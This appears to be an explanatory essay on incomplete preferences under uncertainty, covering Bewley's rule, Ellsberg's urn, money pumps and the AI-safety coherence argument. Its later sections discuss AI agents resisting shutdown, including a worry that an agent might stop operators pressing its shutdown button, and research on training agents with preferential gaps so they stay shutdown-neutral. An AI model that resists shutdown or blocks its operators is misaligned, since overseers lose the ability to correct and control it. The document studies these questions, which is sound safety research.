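The assistant now has one likelihood for each state and one fixed utility function, so it has action coherence. But an observer has to know who the assistant thought was travelling. Savage's theory would also require preferences about impossible acts, such as putting Ana on the plane when only Ben is travelling.

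This doesn't work when both colleagues travel together. The same two people would be on the same plane in either weather, and neither cares about the weather for its own sake. Splitting "plane" into "plane on a clear day" and "plane on a foggy day" would fit the choices, but neither traveller's preferences would justify the split.

The assistant could instead average likelihoods and utilities separately. It would give a clear morning a likelihood of 0.5 and every journey a utility of 0, so it would be indifferent between the plane ticket and the train. Averaging separately seems reasonable when both colleagues are travelling and their agreement is spurious. When only one is travelling, it discards useful information about how the weather relates to the traveller's taste.

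A weaker Pareto principle can support separate averaging. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes a 2016 proposal by Danan and colleagues to respect agreement only when everyone has the same tastes over the relevant outcomes. Ana and Ben have different tastes, so the principle doesn't apply to their shared preference for the plane ticket. Under this principle, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and each belief the group considers plausible is a weighted sum of beliefs its members consider plausible.

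### Agreement over a set of likelihoods

An agent can also decline to average. Truman Bewley, an economist, developed a version of the agreement rule for an agent with one utility function u and a set P of plausible likelihood functions:

f ≿ g if and only if E_p[u(f)] ≥ E_p[u(g)] for every p in P

This is the same idea as the agreement rule for utilities, with likelihoods and utilities swapped. If the chance of fog could be anything from 5% to 40%, the plane ticket's expected utility lies between 0.6 and 0.95. The train's is 0.75, so the assistant has no preference between them.

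In *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity*, Nakamura and Yanagita (2025) contrast Bewley's rule with one under which f is at least as good as g if at least one plausible likelihood function supports it. This alternative is complete, so it ranks the pairs that Bewley's rule leaves unranked, but unlike Bewley's rule it isn't transitive. In the airport example, it makes the plane at least as good as the train and, if coffee is worth little, the train at least as good as the plane with free coffee. But it doesn't make the plane without coffee at least as good as the plane with coffee.

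In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, Cettolin and Riedl tested whether people have the kind of preferences Bewley described. They designed tasks in which certain patterns of choice are consistent with his model but not with models that assume completeness, and they report evidence that such preferences exist.

#### Gaps from beliefs and gaps from tastes

The source of an agent's uncertainty determines which comparisons it can't make. If it is unsure only about likelihoods, it can rank any two guaranteed outcomes. For example, the assistant knows that its user prefers a guaranteed plane to a guaranteed train, even though it can't decide between the tickets.

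An agent that is unsure only about its preferences can compare any two bets that offer the same prize, as long as it is sure that the prize is better than nothing. For example, it can decide whether it would rather provide a hotel night if fog closes the airport or if a strike stops the trains. But it may not be able to choose between a guaranteed seat on a plane and a guaranteed seat on a coach.

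Ok, Ortoleva and Riella (2012), in *Incomplete Preferences Under Uncertainty*, give axioms for an agent with one likelihood function and several utility functions. They prove that, given independence and continuity, an agent satisfies a condition of partial completeness exactly when it fits either this model or Bewley's. Such an agent can have gaps in its preferences, but either all of them come from its beliefs or all of them come from its tastes. Riella (2015), in *On the representation of incomplete preferences under uncertainty*, gives axioms for agents with several likelihood functions and several utility functions.

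#### When both vary

If only likelihoods vary, or only utilities do, averages of the plausible functions provide ways to fill the agent's gaps. This stops being true if both vary. Nau discusses an example by Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane with two pairs, which can be retold with tickets. The coach has a utility of 0 and the plane 1 in both pairs:

| Pair | Likelihood of fog | Utility of the train |
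|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Suppose the assistant prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher under both pairs. Any weighted average of the two pairs' expected utilities respects these preferences, but no average that gives weight to both pairs can be split into a single likelihood and a single utility. With equal weights, for example, the train's utility is 0.325 in fog and about 0.231 on a clear day.

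Pair 1 and pair 2 are therefore the only ways to fill the gaps with one likelihood function and one state-independent utility function. Seidenfeld and colleagues then rule out both by adding two strict preferences about lotteries that give either the plane or the coach. The assistant prefers the train to a lottery with a 10% chance of the plane, and it prefers a lottery with a 40% chance of the plane to the train. Pair 1 makes the train as good as the 10% lottery, and pair 2 makes it as good as the 40% lottery, so each pair violates one of the strict preferences.

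The resulting preferences satisfy all the axioms, yet no expected-utility maximiser with state-independent utilities could share them. So an agent can have consistent but incomplete preferences that it can't complete without letting its utilities depend on the state.

Nau's own axioms avoid this extreme case by starting from weak preferences and using a stronger continuity condition. Nau proves that, without completeness or state independence, an agent's preferences correspond to a convex set of state-dependent functions, one that includes every average of its members. Adding the usual axiom of state independence only guarantees that at least one function in the set factors into a probability and a utility. Nau needs a stronger axiom to represent the preferences entirely by such pairs.

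### Maximin and Ellsberg's urn

Maximin, the rule that chooses the option with the best worst case, also works with a set of likelihoods. In the airport example, the plane's lowest value is 0.6 and the train's is 0.75, so the assistant books the train.

Unlike maximin over utility functions, maximin over likelihoods doesn't need a common scale or zero point, because it uses the same utility function throughout.

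Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2009), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, combine maximin with Bewley's rule, using the same set of likelihoods for both. Their decision-maker uses Bewley's rule for preferences that she could convince others are right, and maximin for choices that others couldn't convince her are wrong. They compare Bewley's rule to criminal law, which requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and maximin to civil law, where the court has to decide between the parties even if the case is less clear.

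Maximin can produce choices that no single likelihood function fits. The best-known example comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiments. In the version given by Halpern (2018), in *Using Sets of Probability Measures to Represent Uncertainty*, a bag contains 100 marbles, of which 30 are red. The other 70 are blue or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one marble, and each bet pays $1 if it has the right colour:

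| Bet | Lowest chance of winning | Highest chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30% | 30% |
| Blue | 0% | 70% |
| Red or yellow | 30% | 100% |
| Blue or yellow | 70% | 70% |

Most people would rather bet on red than on blue, but would also rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow". If they had a single likelihood for each colour, the first preference would mean that red is more likely than blue. The second would mean that blue is more likely than red, since both bets win on yellow. Changing the utility function doesn't remove the contradiction, because the only outcomes are $1 and nothing.

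Maximin fits both choices, since 30% beats 0% and 70% beats 30%. Under Bewley's rule, an agent has no preference in either case, so it may make the same two choices. But it would need a different likelihood function to support each one.

The bag also shows how maximin violates independence. A maximin agent prefers red to blue and red to yellow. But if it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to bet on blue or yellow, its chance of winning is 35% whatever is in the bag, so it prefers the coin toss to red.

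Learning can also change a maximin agent's choices in strange ways. In a puzzle Halpern discusses, a fair lottery has selected one of three prisoners, a, b and c, to be pardoned. Prisoner a asks the jailer to name one of the other two who will be executed, and the jailer truthfully names b. If a is to be pardoned, the jailer could have named either b or c, and nobody knows how he would choose.

Before the jailer answers, a's chance of a pardon is exactly one third. After he names b, it could be anything from 0 to one half, depending on how he chooses whom to name, and the same would be true if he had named c. Suppose a maximin agent whose utility is proportional to money can choose between 25 cents for certain and a bet that pays $1 if a is pardoned. It would take the bet before the jailer answers but the 25 cents after either answer. It knows in advance that the evidence will change its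 choice, whichever prisoner the jailer names.

### Testing people's choices

Choices like Ellsberg's show that some behaviour doesn't fit a single likelihood function, but not how common such behaviour is. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) studies this by reanalysing data from an experiment that Ahn and colleagues published in 2014.

In the experiment, 154 people each made 50 investment choices. Each time, they divided a budget among three securities, whose prices varied from choice to choice. Each security paid out in a different state. Participants knew that state 2 had a probability of one third, but not how the remaining two thirds was divided between states 1 and 3. Dembo and colleagues compared the results with those of a similar experiment in which 168 people knew that all three states were equally likely.

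The design allows a version of Ellsberg's paradox. Suppose a participant buys more of security 2 than of security 1, even though security 1 is cheaper. With a single likelihood function, this makes sense only if state 1 is less likely than state 2, which has a probability of one third. If the prices of securities 1 and 3 are then swapped and the participant swaps the amounts too, the probability of state 3 must also be below one third. These can't both be true, because the probabilities of states 1 and 3 add up to two thirds.

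Only 20 of the 154 participants made choices that exactly fit some utility function over portfolios, and none exactly fit expected utility. Dembo and colleagues therefore scored each participant on each theory, based on how much the budgets would have to shrink to remove all conflicts between the participant's choices and the theory. A score of 0.9 means that, judged by that theory, the participant wasted up to 10% of each budget.

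| Theory | Participants scoring above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility with equal likelihoods | 28.6% |
| Weighted average of the worst and best cases | 39.6% |
| Any rule based on equal likelihoods that avoids dominated portfolios | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two rules fits better | 50.0% |
| Any rule that treats states 1 and 3 alike and avoids dominated portfolios | 68.2% |

The last row gives an upper limit for the usual models with several likelihood functions. The weighted average of worst and best cases was the better fit for 42.9% of participants, and a rule based on equal likelihoods was the better fit for 44.8%. One participant, who almost always bought nearly equal amounts of securities 1 and 3, scored 0.943 for consistency with some utility function over portfolios but only 0.660 for consistency with expected utility.

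Overall, people were no less consistent with expected utility when they didn't know the probabilities. Their scores had a statistically indistinguishable distribution from those in the experiment with known probabilities. But the two experiments differed in how much other theories could explain. When the probabilities were unknown, allowing several likelihood functions accounted for more than half of the departure from expected utility for 80 of the 154 participants.

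A more flexible theory will always fit at least as well, so this improvement could have come from the added flexibility alone. Dembo and colleagues checked by simulating people who followed a rule based on equal likelihoods but made random errors. Allowing several likelihood functions improved the fit less for the simulated people than for the real ones. Replacing equal likelihoods with any other single set of likelihoods didn't improve the fit much.

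The securities all paid in the same tokens, so participants had little reason to doubt which outcomes they preferred. The results are therefore mainly evidence about uncertainty over likelihoods. Dembo and colleagues found that every participant whose choices contained a cycle had at least one pair of choices that directly contradicted each other. They interpret such contradictions as a sign of incomplete preferences, although careless choices could also produce them.

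## Does an agent without a complete ranking lose anything by it?

An agent without a complete ranking can lose something it wants, but it can avoid this if it remembers what it has turned down and knows which offers are coming. AI researchers care about such losses because some have argued that capable agents will become expected-utility maximisers to avoid them.

### The coherence argument

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, sets out this argument in *There are no coherence theorems* in order to criticise it:

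- Unless an agent acts as an expected-utility maximiser, it is liable to pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- Sufficiently advanced AI agents will therefore act as expected-utility maximisers.

A dominated strategy is a plan that gives the agent something it itself likes less than what another available plan would have given. People who make this argument often add that expected-utility maximisers are likely to seek power and resources, and to resist being shut down.

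Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, begins his case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* with the usual objection to circular preferences. A trader can charge an agent with such preferences for a series of swaps that leaves it with what it had at the start.

Another of Yudkowsky's examples involves trade-offs. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, so if she likes apples, she would have done better not to trade, however she values them against oranges. Yudkowsky argues that if no exchange rate fits all of her trades, she could have traded differently and ended up with more of one fruit and no less of the other. He makes the same point about a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as possible with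 $100 million. Apart from options too large for the remaining budget, either the administrator's spending fits a single price per life, or he could have saved more lives by spending the money differently.

Yudkowsky also gives a money pump for preferences like Allais's. A money pump is a series of trades that an agent finds acceptable individually but that together leave it worse off. Suppose someone prefers $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If a coin lands heads, they get nothing. If it lands tails, a switch determines whether they get $1 million for certain or the 90% chance of $5 million.

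The switch starts at the certain $1 million. Before the toss, they pay a penny to move it because they prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the coin lands tails, they pay another penny to move it back. Leaving the switch alone would have been cheaper however the coin landed. But this money pump works only on someone who doesn't think ahead, because anyone who foresaw the second payment would know that the first one bought nothing.

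Yudkowsky describes his examples as intuitive arguments that a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. He also accepts that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but he thinks a powerful machine might still look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its mistakes.

### A money pump for preferential gaps

Circular preferences and Allais's preferences conflict with expected utility even if the agent can compare every pair of options. The argument against an agent with preferential gaps requires a different money pump. Thornley discusses one that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested in 1997. The agent prefers A to A−, but has no preference between B and either of them. It trades A for B, then B for A−.

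Suppose again that the booking assistant acts only on preferences that u1 and u2 share. The plane is worth 10 more than the coach under u1, the coach is worth 10 more than the plane under u2, and free coffee adds 0.1 under both. The assistant starts with a coach ticket that includes coffee. A trader offers to swap it for a plane ticket, then offers to swap the plane ticket for a coach ticket without coffee. The assistant's preferences permit both trades, but if it makes both, it loses the coffee.

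The reverse of this pump is a missed gain. The assistant starts with a coach ticket without coffee. It can swap this for a plane ticket, then swap the plane ticket for a coach ticket with coffee. If it refuses the first swap, it keeps its original ticket when it could have had a coach ticket with coffee.

What the assistant ends up with depends on its trading policy:

| Policy | Starts with coffee; the last offer is a coach without it | Starts without coffee; the last offer is a coach with it |
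|---|---|---|
| Accept any trade that isn't for something worse | Coach without coffee | Coach with coffee |
| Trade only for something better | Coach with coffee | Coach without coffee |
| Never take anything worse than an option already turned down | Coach with coffee, or plane | Any of the three tickets |
| Also look ahead, and reject any plan that ends with something worse than another plan would give | Coach with coffee, or plane | Plane, or coach with coffee |

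An agent incurs the loss by accepting every trade that isn't for something worse, and misses the gain by trading only for something better. Thornley proposes that the agent never take anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After swapping its coach ticket with coffee for a plane ticket, the assistant must refuse to trade the plane ticket for a coach ticket without coffee. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, because it has no preference between those two tickets.

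In the reverse case, remembering past offers isn't enough, because the trader hasn't yet offered the coffee when the assistant makes its first choice. An assistant that looks ahead will see that keeping its original ticket is worse than another plan, so it will accept the plane ticket. It can then keep that ticket or take the coach with coffee.

#### When the policy is safe

Thornley proves that a rule about past offers will never force an agent to choose something it likes less if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades will be available, and it can predict its own later choices.

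Suppose the agent has given up A and must choose between B and C. The policy would force it to act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A and left C, which the agent likes less than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. But then the agent would have foreseen that both options were worse than A, and it wouldn't have given up A.

Without foresight, the agent can end up with a worse option than one it gave up. Suppose the assistant swaps its coach ticket with coffee for a plane ticket, and the airline unexpectedly cancels the flight. The airline offers a coach ticket without coffee or nothing at all, both worse than the original ticket. Thornley would attribute this loss to the agent's lack of knowledge. An agent with complete preferences could suffer the same loss.

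#### Gustafsson's stronger pump

In Chang's pump, the agent's preferences permit the loss but don't force it. Gustafsson has constructed a pump that he thinks does force an agent with gaps into a loss. This pump relies on decision-tree separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on the parts of the decision tree the agent can still reach. A decision tree is a diagram of the choices an agent may face and where each one leads.

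Under separability, an assistant holding a plane ticket may rationally swap it for a coach ticket without coffee, even if it previously gave up a coach ticket with coffee. Gustafsson thinks the two trades together are still irrational, and that an irrational sequence of choices must include at least one irrational choice. The mistake must therefore be the first trade, in which the assistant gave up the coach ticket with coffee. He concludes that an agent must keep A whenever the alternative is a later choice between A− and B, and uses this requirement to build his pump.

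Thornley's policy violates separability, because the assistant's response to an offer depends on what it gave up earlier. Gustafsson could object that a ticket the assistant can no longer get shouldn't affect what it does now. But his book is about what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable agents will do. A capable agent can avoid the loss by keeping a record of what it has turned down. Someone who assumes that advanced agents will avoid dominated strategies has little reason to assume they won't use this method.

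### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley also argues that none of the theorems cited in the coherence argument show that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. Dominated strategies don't appear in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem or Savage's theorem. Dutch book arguments show that an agent whose credences break the rules of probability will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, but they don't restrict the agent's preferences.

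Yudkowsky suggests that the real argument for expected utility is Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which concerns policies for choosing actions based on observations. According to the theorem, a policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible set of circumstances a positive probability. But the theorem assumes that the agent already has complete and transitive preferences about its actions in each set of circumstances, so it doesn't apply to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

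Gustafsson also gives money-pump arguments for the other von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but these assume completeness. Thornley therefore thinks that if the argument for completeness fails, money pumps don't establish the other axioms either.

A critic commenting on Thornley's essay objected that its title was wrong. The critic argued that the theorems are real and relevant to coherence, and that the same reasoning would let someone declare that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because those theorems' assumptions might not hold. This dispute is mostly about what counts as a coherence theorem. Thornley replied that even under the critic's broader definition, the theorems don't support the claim about dominated strategies.

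The critic also doubted that anyone believes every advanced AI will maximise expected utility exactly. A powerful machine might violate an axiom only in a trivial situation that never comes up, which would hardly affect arguments about its dangers. Thornley answered that he was challenging the weaker claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility will pursue a dominated strategy in at least one situation. This supports his point about the theorems but doesn't show that the gaps in a capable agent's preferences would be large enough to matter. The critic asked for a realistic example of a highly capable and useful system with incomplete preferences.

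### The committee model

In 2019 the AI researcher John Wentworth had also argued that an agent could have gaps in its ranking without losing anything. In *Why Subagents?*, he describes such an agent as a committee that acts only when its members agree. In his example, one member wants pepperoni on a pizza whether or not it has mushrooms, and the other wants mushrooms whether or not it has pepperoni. They will agree to add a missing topping, but never to swap one topping for the other. For the booking assistant, the members would be u1 and u2.

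Wentworth argues that a committee can represent any preferences over a finite number of outcomes, as long as they don't go in a circle. Each member has its own utility function, and the committee accepts a change only if no member is worse off. He thinks many real systems work this way. In a financial market, for example, traders won't give away their wealth to each other. The market's next move can depend on how wealth is distributed among them, even if prices are the same, so no single utility function describes it.

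Wentworth left uncertain outcomes as an open problem. In his model, a gap in the ranking counts as a preference for whatever the agent already has, so the agent trades only for something better. This protects the committee from Chang's pump but not from the mirror image of that pump.

### A contract between the members

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and David Lorell argue that the committee's members would agree to a contract that fills its gaps. In their example, two people share a pizza and have these utilities:

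| Pizza | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom, John will veto a swap for anchovy, and if they have anchovy, David will veto a swap for pepperoni. They could do better by agreeing to give up both vetoes. Their joint ranking would then be complete, with pepperoni first, anchovy second and mushroom third.

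If one swap comes up more often than the other, a simple exchange of vetoes might be a bad deal for John or David, so Wentworth and Lorell make the contract random. Suppose the pair have a 40% chance of starting with mushroom and being offered anchovy, and a 60% chance of starting with anchovy and being offered pepperoni. John always gives up his veto on the first swap, and David gives up his on the second with a probability of two thirds. They still have a 60% chance of ending up with anchovy, but the other 40% is now pepperoni instead of mushroom. Each person's expected utility rises by 0.4.

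Wentworth and Lorell argue that a contract like this is available whenever an agent prefers B to A but has no preference between C and either of them. An agent without any such trio of options can treat the remaining gaps in its ranking as ties, and a utility function over outcomes then fits its preferences. They conclude that only a utility maximiser can avoid dominated strategies.

Wentworth and Lorell present this as an intuitive argument and list several of its assumptions. The members must have the same beliefs about which offers are coming and be able to make binding agreements. They must also think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell admit that this combination is odd, but it could make sense if a designer or a training process set the agent's preferences in advance.

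#### Thornley's reply

Thornley objected that Wentworth and Lorell considered only one policy, in which any member can veto a trade. If David and John could see that accepting anchovy would lead to an offer of pepperoni, they could accept both trades without a contract. If they couldn't see this, they wouldn't know they had missed anything, so they would have no reason to change their preferences.

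A designer could think ahead on behalf of a short-sighted agent and fill the gaps in its ranking, but Thornley argued that even this might not help. Suppose the assistant must choose between a coach and a plane. Half the time, choosing the plane would lead to an offer of a coach with coffee. The other half, choosing the coach would lead to an offer of a plane with coffee. An assistant that always chooses the coach will miss the better version of its ticket half the time, and so will one that always chooses the plane or picks at random. Filling the gap reduces missed gains only if the designer knows which kind of situation is more common.

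This reply limits what the contract argument shows about agents that can plan for themselves. But short-sighted agents could still matter for AI, because developers train systems on many examples before anyone uses them. Thornley accepted that training might make complete preferences hard to avoid, and said he was still working on the question.

### Petersen's proof

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* gives a more general defence of agents without a complete ranking. Petersen calls an agent invulnerable if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, and proves that agents with incomplete preferences can be invulnerable in decision trees of any size.

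The proof needs only Suzumura consistency, a condition weaker than transitivity that rules out any circle of preferences that includes a strict one. Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, argues that rationality requires no more than this and proposes a choice rule for agents that meet this condition. Under the rule, the agent rejects every option it likes less than another, then any option it considers exactly as good as a rejected one.

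Petersen adapts this rule to whole plans. At each point the agent finds the acceptable plans among those still open to it. It then follows any of these that wasn't worse than another plan it could have followed earlier. The agent therefore has to look ahead and remember its earlier options.

The details depend on how the agent plans. If it makes a new plan at every step, Petersen's proof requires that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition isn't needed for an agent that works backwards from its last possible choices. An agent that makes one plan at the start and sticks to it is the easiest case, because it never carries out a plan that looked worse than another when it began.

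Petersen's agent may be uncertain about events, but it assigns them precise likelihoods. The proof therefore covers gaps in the ranking that come from tastes, like the assistant's, but not those that come from unsettled likelihoods, as in Bewley's model.

### Does the agent end up acting as if its ranking were complete?

Each option an agent turns down can restrict what it may accept later. After enough choices, these restrictions might leave it acting just like an agent with a complete ranking. Petersen calls this trammelling.

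Petersen argues that trammelling doesn't happen if the agent knows its decision tree. The example is a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up. But it could have gone to the water instead, and nothing it has done since shows that it prefers hay.

Surprises can have more effect. Suppose the assistant trades a coach ticket with coffee for a plane ticket, thinking that this is its last choice, and is then unexpectedly offered a coach ticket without coffee. It has no preference between this and the plane ticket, but it must keep the plane ticket because it has already given up the coach ticket with coffee, which is better than the one on offer.

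Petersen proves a limit on this effect for transitive preferences and decision trees without chance events. Suppose the agent's options fall into classes, and it can compare any two options in the same class but never options from different classes. If coach tickets formed one class and plane tickets another, the agent would always remain free to choose between the best coach ticket and the best plane ticket.

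Petersen's limit doesn't cover the booking assistant's preferences, because they don't divide this way. A coach ticket with an extra worth 11 under both utility functions would score higher than the plane under both. The assistant could compare this ticket with the plane and with an ordinary coach ticket, but it couldn't compare the plane with the ordinary coach ticket.

#### Wentworth's objection

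Wentworth wasn't convinced by the argument about known decision trees. In his view, Petersen's agent picks a plan at the start and from then on behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so the gaps in its preferences disappear immediately instead of gradually. Petersen replied that choosing a plan doesn't make the agent prefer it. If offered the same options again, the agent might choose differently, which would surprise an observer who had inferred a strict preference.

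Planning several choices together can make this difference disappear. Suppose the assistant books two journeys, and its user's utilities add up across them. On Monday it can book the plane or the coach, and on Tuesday the plane or the coach with coffee:

| Monday | Tuesday | Total under u1 | Total under u2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plane | Plane | 20 | 0 |
| Plane | Coach with coffee | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Coach | Plane | 10 | 10 |
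| Coach | Coach with coffee | 0.1 | 20.1 |

If the assistant treats each day separately, it may book the coach on Monday and the plane on Tuesday. As before, its preference for coffee means that no single utility function fits this pair of bookings. The pair is also worse under both u1 and u2 than booking the plane on Monday and the coach with coffee on Tuesday. An assistant that planned both days together would reject the worse pair, and each of the three remaining plans fits some fixed average of u1 and u2.

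Yudkowsky's argument about Alice works in the same way. She may have no settled view of how many apples an orange is worth, but if she never wastes fruit, some exchange rate will fit her trades. More generally, Evren's result for sets of utility functions implies that if an agent can toss coins to choose between its plans, every plan it may follow is best under some weighted average of its utility functions.

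Wentworth is therefore right about the agent's behaviour within a single plan, at least if it can randomise, but Petersen is right that the agent could have started with a different plan and that its preferences did not determine which one. The more of its choices an agent plans together, the more its behaviour will look like that of an expected-utility maximiser. The gaps in its preferences will show up mainly across problems it plans separately. For example, an assistant that books tickets for many users and starts afresh with each one could use different weights every time.

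### Training agents to have gaps

Thornley wants to use preferential gaps to build AI agents that don't resist shutdown. Such an agent would prefer one history to another only if both were the same length. It could prefer doing a task well to doing it badly in the same amount of time, but it wouldn't prefer a long history to a short one, so it would have less reason to keep itself running.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to behave this way using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. They designed a reward function called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Histories and tested the agents in gridworlds, simple simulated environments made of squares. They scored each agent on usefulness and on neutrality, meaning how evenly it randomised among the available lengths. The trained agents scored close to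 the maximum on both.

This shows that training can produce the intended pattern in a simple environment, but the pattern might not persist in an agent that makes long plans in a more complicated one. Wentworth worries that an agent following Petersen's rule might pick a plan in which nobody presses its shutdown button, then stop its operators from pressing it. He wants an agent that never spends resources to affect whether the button gets pressed, whatever plan it has chosen.

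Petersen agrees that having several acceptable plans isn't enough to make an agent safe to shut down. Thornley's proposal adds conditions for choices under uncertainty. One of them requires, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between earlier and later shutdowns. At the time of the exchange with Wentworth, Petersen hadn't yet worked out formally how an agent that followed both these conditions and the rule for avoiding losses would behave.

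## What must an observer see to tell whether an agent maximises expected utility?

An observer can't tell from a list of an agent's past actions whether it maximises expected utility, because every such list fits some utility function. The observer first has to decide which outcomes count as the same, then see the agent choose among those outcomes in different combinations. Even then, the choices may not reveal what the agent believes or which options it thought it had.

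### Why every behaviour fits some utility function

Suppose the booking assistant swaps a plane ticket for a train ticket, the train ticket for a coach ticket and the coach ticket for the original plane ticket, paying $1 each time. If the outcomes are tickets and money, and the assistant prefers more money, no utility function fits these swaps. But if an outcome is the agent's whole history, including everything it did, the assistant has maximised a utility function that gives 1 to the history with exactly these swaps and 0 to every other history. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits this point to the AI researcher Rohin Shah.

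The problem remains even if the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Let h be the history so far and a the next action, and define

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that acted differently would score less. If an agent could extend its life by acting differently once, the function must also give 0 to every step after the change. This construction works even for a robot whose motors are wired to a random-number generator, so the robot maximises a utility function although it pursues no goal.

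Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem allows anything to count as an outcome, including a whole history, so it doesn't rule this out. Its axioms restrict how an agent chooses among several lotteries over the same outcomes, but a whole history happens only once, so the observer never sees two choices that could conflict. A researcher can restart a program from the same state and offer it a different pair of tickets each time, but this can reveal a conflict only if the researcher counts a plane ticket as the same outcome whatever else was on offer.

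### Which outcomes count as the same?

One restriction is to let utility depend only on the state of the world at a single moment. The circular swaps then look like a mistake, because the assistant ends up with the same ticket and $3 less. But this restriction excludes some ordinary goals, because the state of the world at any one moment may not show whether they were achieved. For example, someone may want to play a whole song, not just its last note, or to write a book that somebody reads every year for a thousand years.

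The restriction is also too weak, because the world is never in exactly the same state twice. After three swaps, it is later and the assistant's log is longer. The axioms allow a utility function to give great weight to the length of a log.

Another approach treats two histories as the same outcome unless they differ in something that a person might care about or that the agent's training might reward. A seat on tonight's plane is then the same outcome whatever swaps came before it. Two random sequences of twitches also count as the same outcome, so no utility function can assign a higher value to the robot's exact sequence. This gives the claim content, but that content comes from a judgement about what matters, not from the theorem. Defenders of the coherence argument say that training justifies the judgement, because developers score AI systems on results, and systems that go in circles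 get poor results. That argument gives a reason to expect certain behaviour from trained systems, but it does not derive the behaviour from the axioms.

A utility function that gives every outcome the same utility still fits all behaviour, since an indifferent agent may choose anything. The observer can rule this out by checking whether the agent will give something up to get one outcome instead of another. If the observer doesn't know the agent's beliefs, strange enough beliefs can also make almost any short record of choices consistent with maximising expected utility. For example, an assistant that never books a flight may love flying but be convinced that every plane is about to crash.

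How the observer defines outcomes also affects whether coherence predicts anything. Suppose an agent can go left, which leads to one final outcome, or right, where it can pick any of three others. Of all the ways to assign four different utilities to these outcomes, three quarters put the best outcome on the right. An observer who knows that the agent is coherent, but not what it values, therefore has some evidence that it will go right and keep its options open. But if the outcomes are complete sequences of actions and observations, and equally many sequences follow each first move, the same calculation favours neither move. The calculation also assumes that every assignment is equally likely, which may be wrong for a trained agent.

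Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, treats the claim that advanced AI will maximise expected utility as a claim only about behaviour, but adds that such a model has little point unless it yields useful predictions. According to a summary by Harris, Bales then rejects the claim that it does. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, likewise consider expected-utility analysis only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave.

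Some violations of the axioms would escape any finite test. Bales describes an agent that violates continuity because it pays a penny to avoid a 10% risk of some bad outcome, a penny to avoid a 1% risk, a penny to avoid a 0.1% risk, and so on without end. But if 0.01% is the smallest risk the observer tries, the observed choices also fit an expected-utility maximiser for which the bad outcome is more than 10,000 times as bad as losing a penny.

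### Separating beliefs from utilities

Suppose the outcomes are settled and the assistant has to decide whether to pay extra for a refundable ticket. It gives a likelihood of p to the client cancelling the meeting. If the client cancels, the refund is worth b units of utility to the user. If not, the extra fee costs her c units. An expected-utility maximiser buys the refundable ticket when

p·b > (1 − p)·c

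which is the same as (p/(1 − p))·(b/c) > 1. The choice depends only on the odds of a cancellation multiplied by the ratio of benefit to cost. Two assistants with very different beliefs can therefore agree:

| | p | b | c | Odds | b/c | Odds × b/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 0.2 | 5 | 1 | 0.25 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Second assistant | 0.5 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Both assistants buy the refundable ticket. If the cost of the fee rises by half, the product falls to about 0.83 for both, and both stop buying it. Watching them learn doesn't help either, because a message that is twice as likely if the meeting will go ahead as if it will be cancelled halves each assistant's odds of cancellation and lowers both products to 0.625. The observer therefore can't tell whether an assistant thinks a cancellation is unlikely but values a refund highly, or thinks a cancellation is quite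 likely and values a refund only moderately.

An observer can tell the two assistants apart by offering each a gamble that gives the same benefit with a stated probability q and otherwise has the same cost. The first assistant accepts if q is above 1/6 and the second only if q is above 4/9, so only the first would accept at q = 0.3. This test assumes that each assistant believes the stated probability and values a refund the same however it comes about. Researchers can also ask a language model how likely it thinks each outcome is and compare its answers with its choices.

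An observer who already knows the utilities can check whether a single likelihood function fits everything an agent does. Gilboa and Samuelson (2022), in *What were you thinking?*, imagine questioning a fund manager about the beliefs behind her valuations. Suppose one investment pays 1 unit of utility in the first of two states and nothing in the second, another does the reverse, and she values each at 0.4. Together they pay 1 for certain, so under any single likelihood function their values must add up to 1, but hers add up to 0.8.

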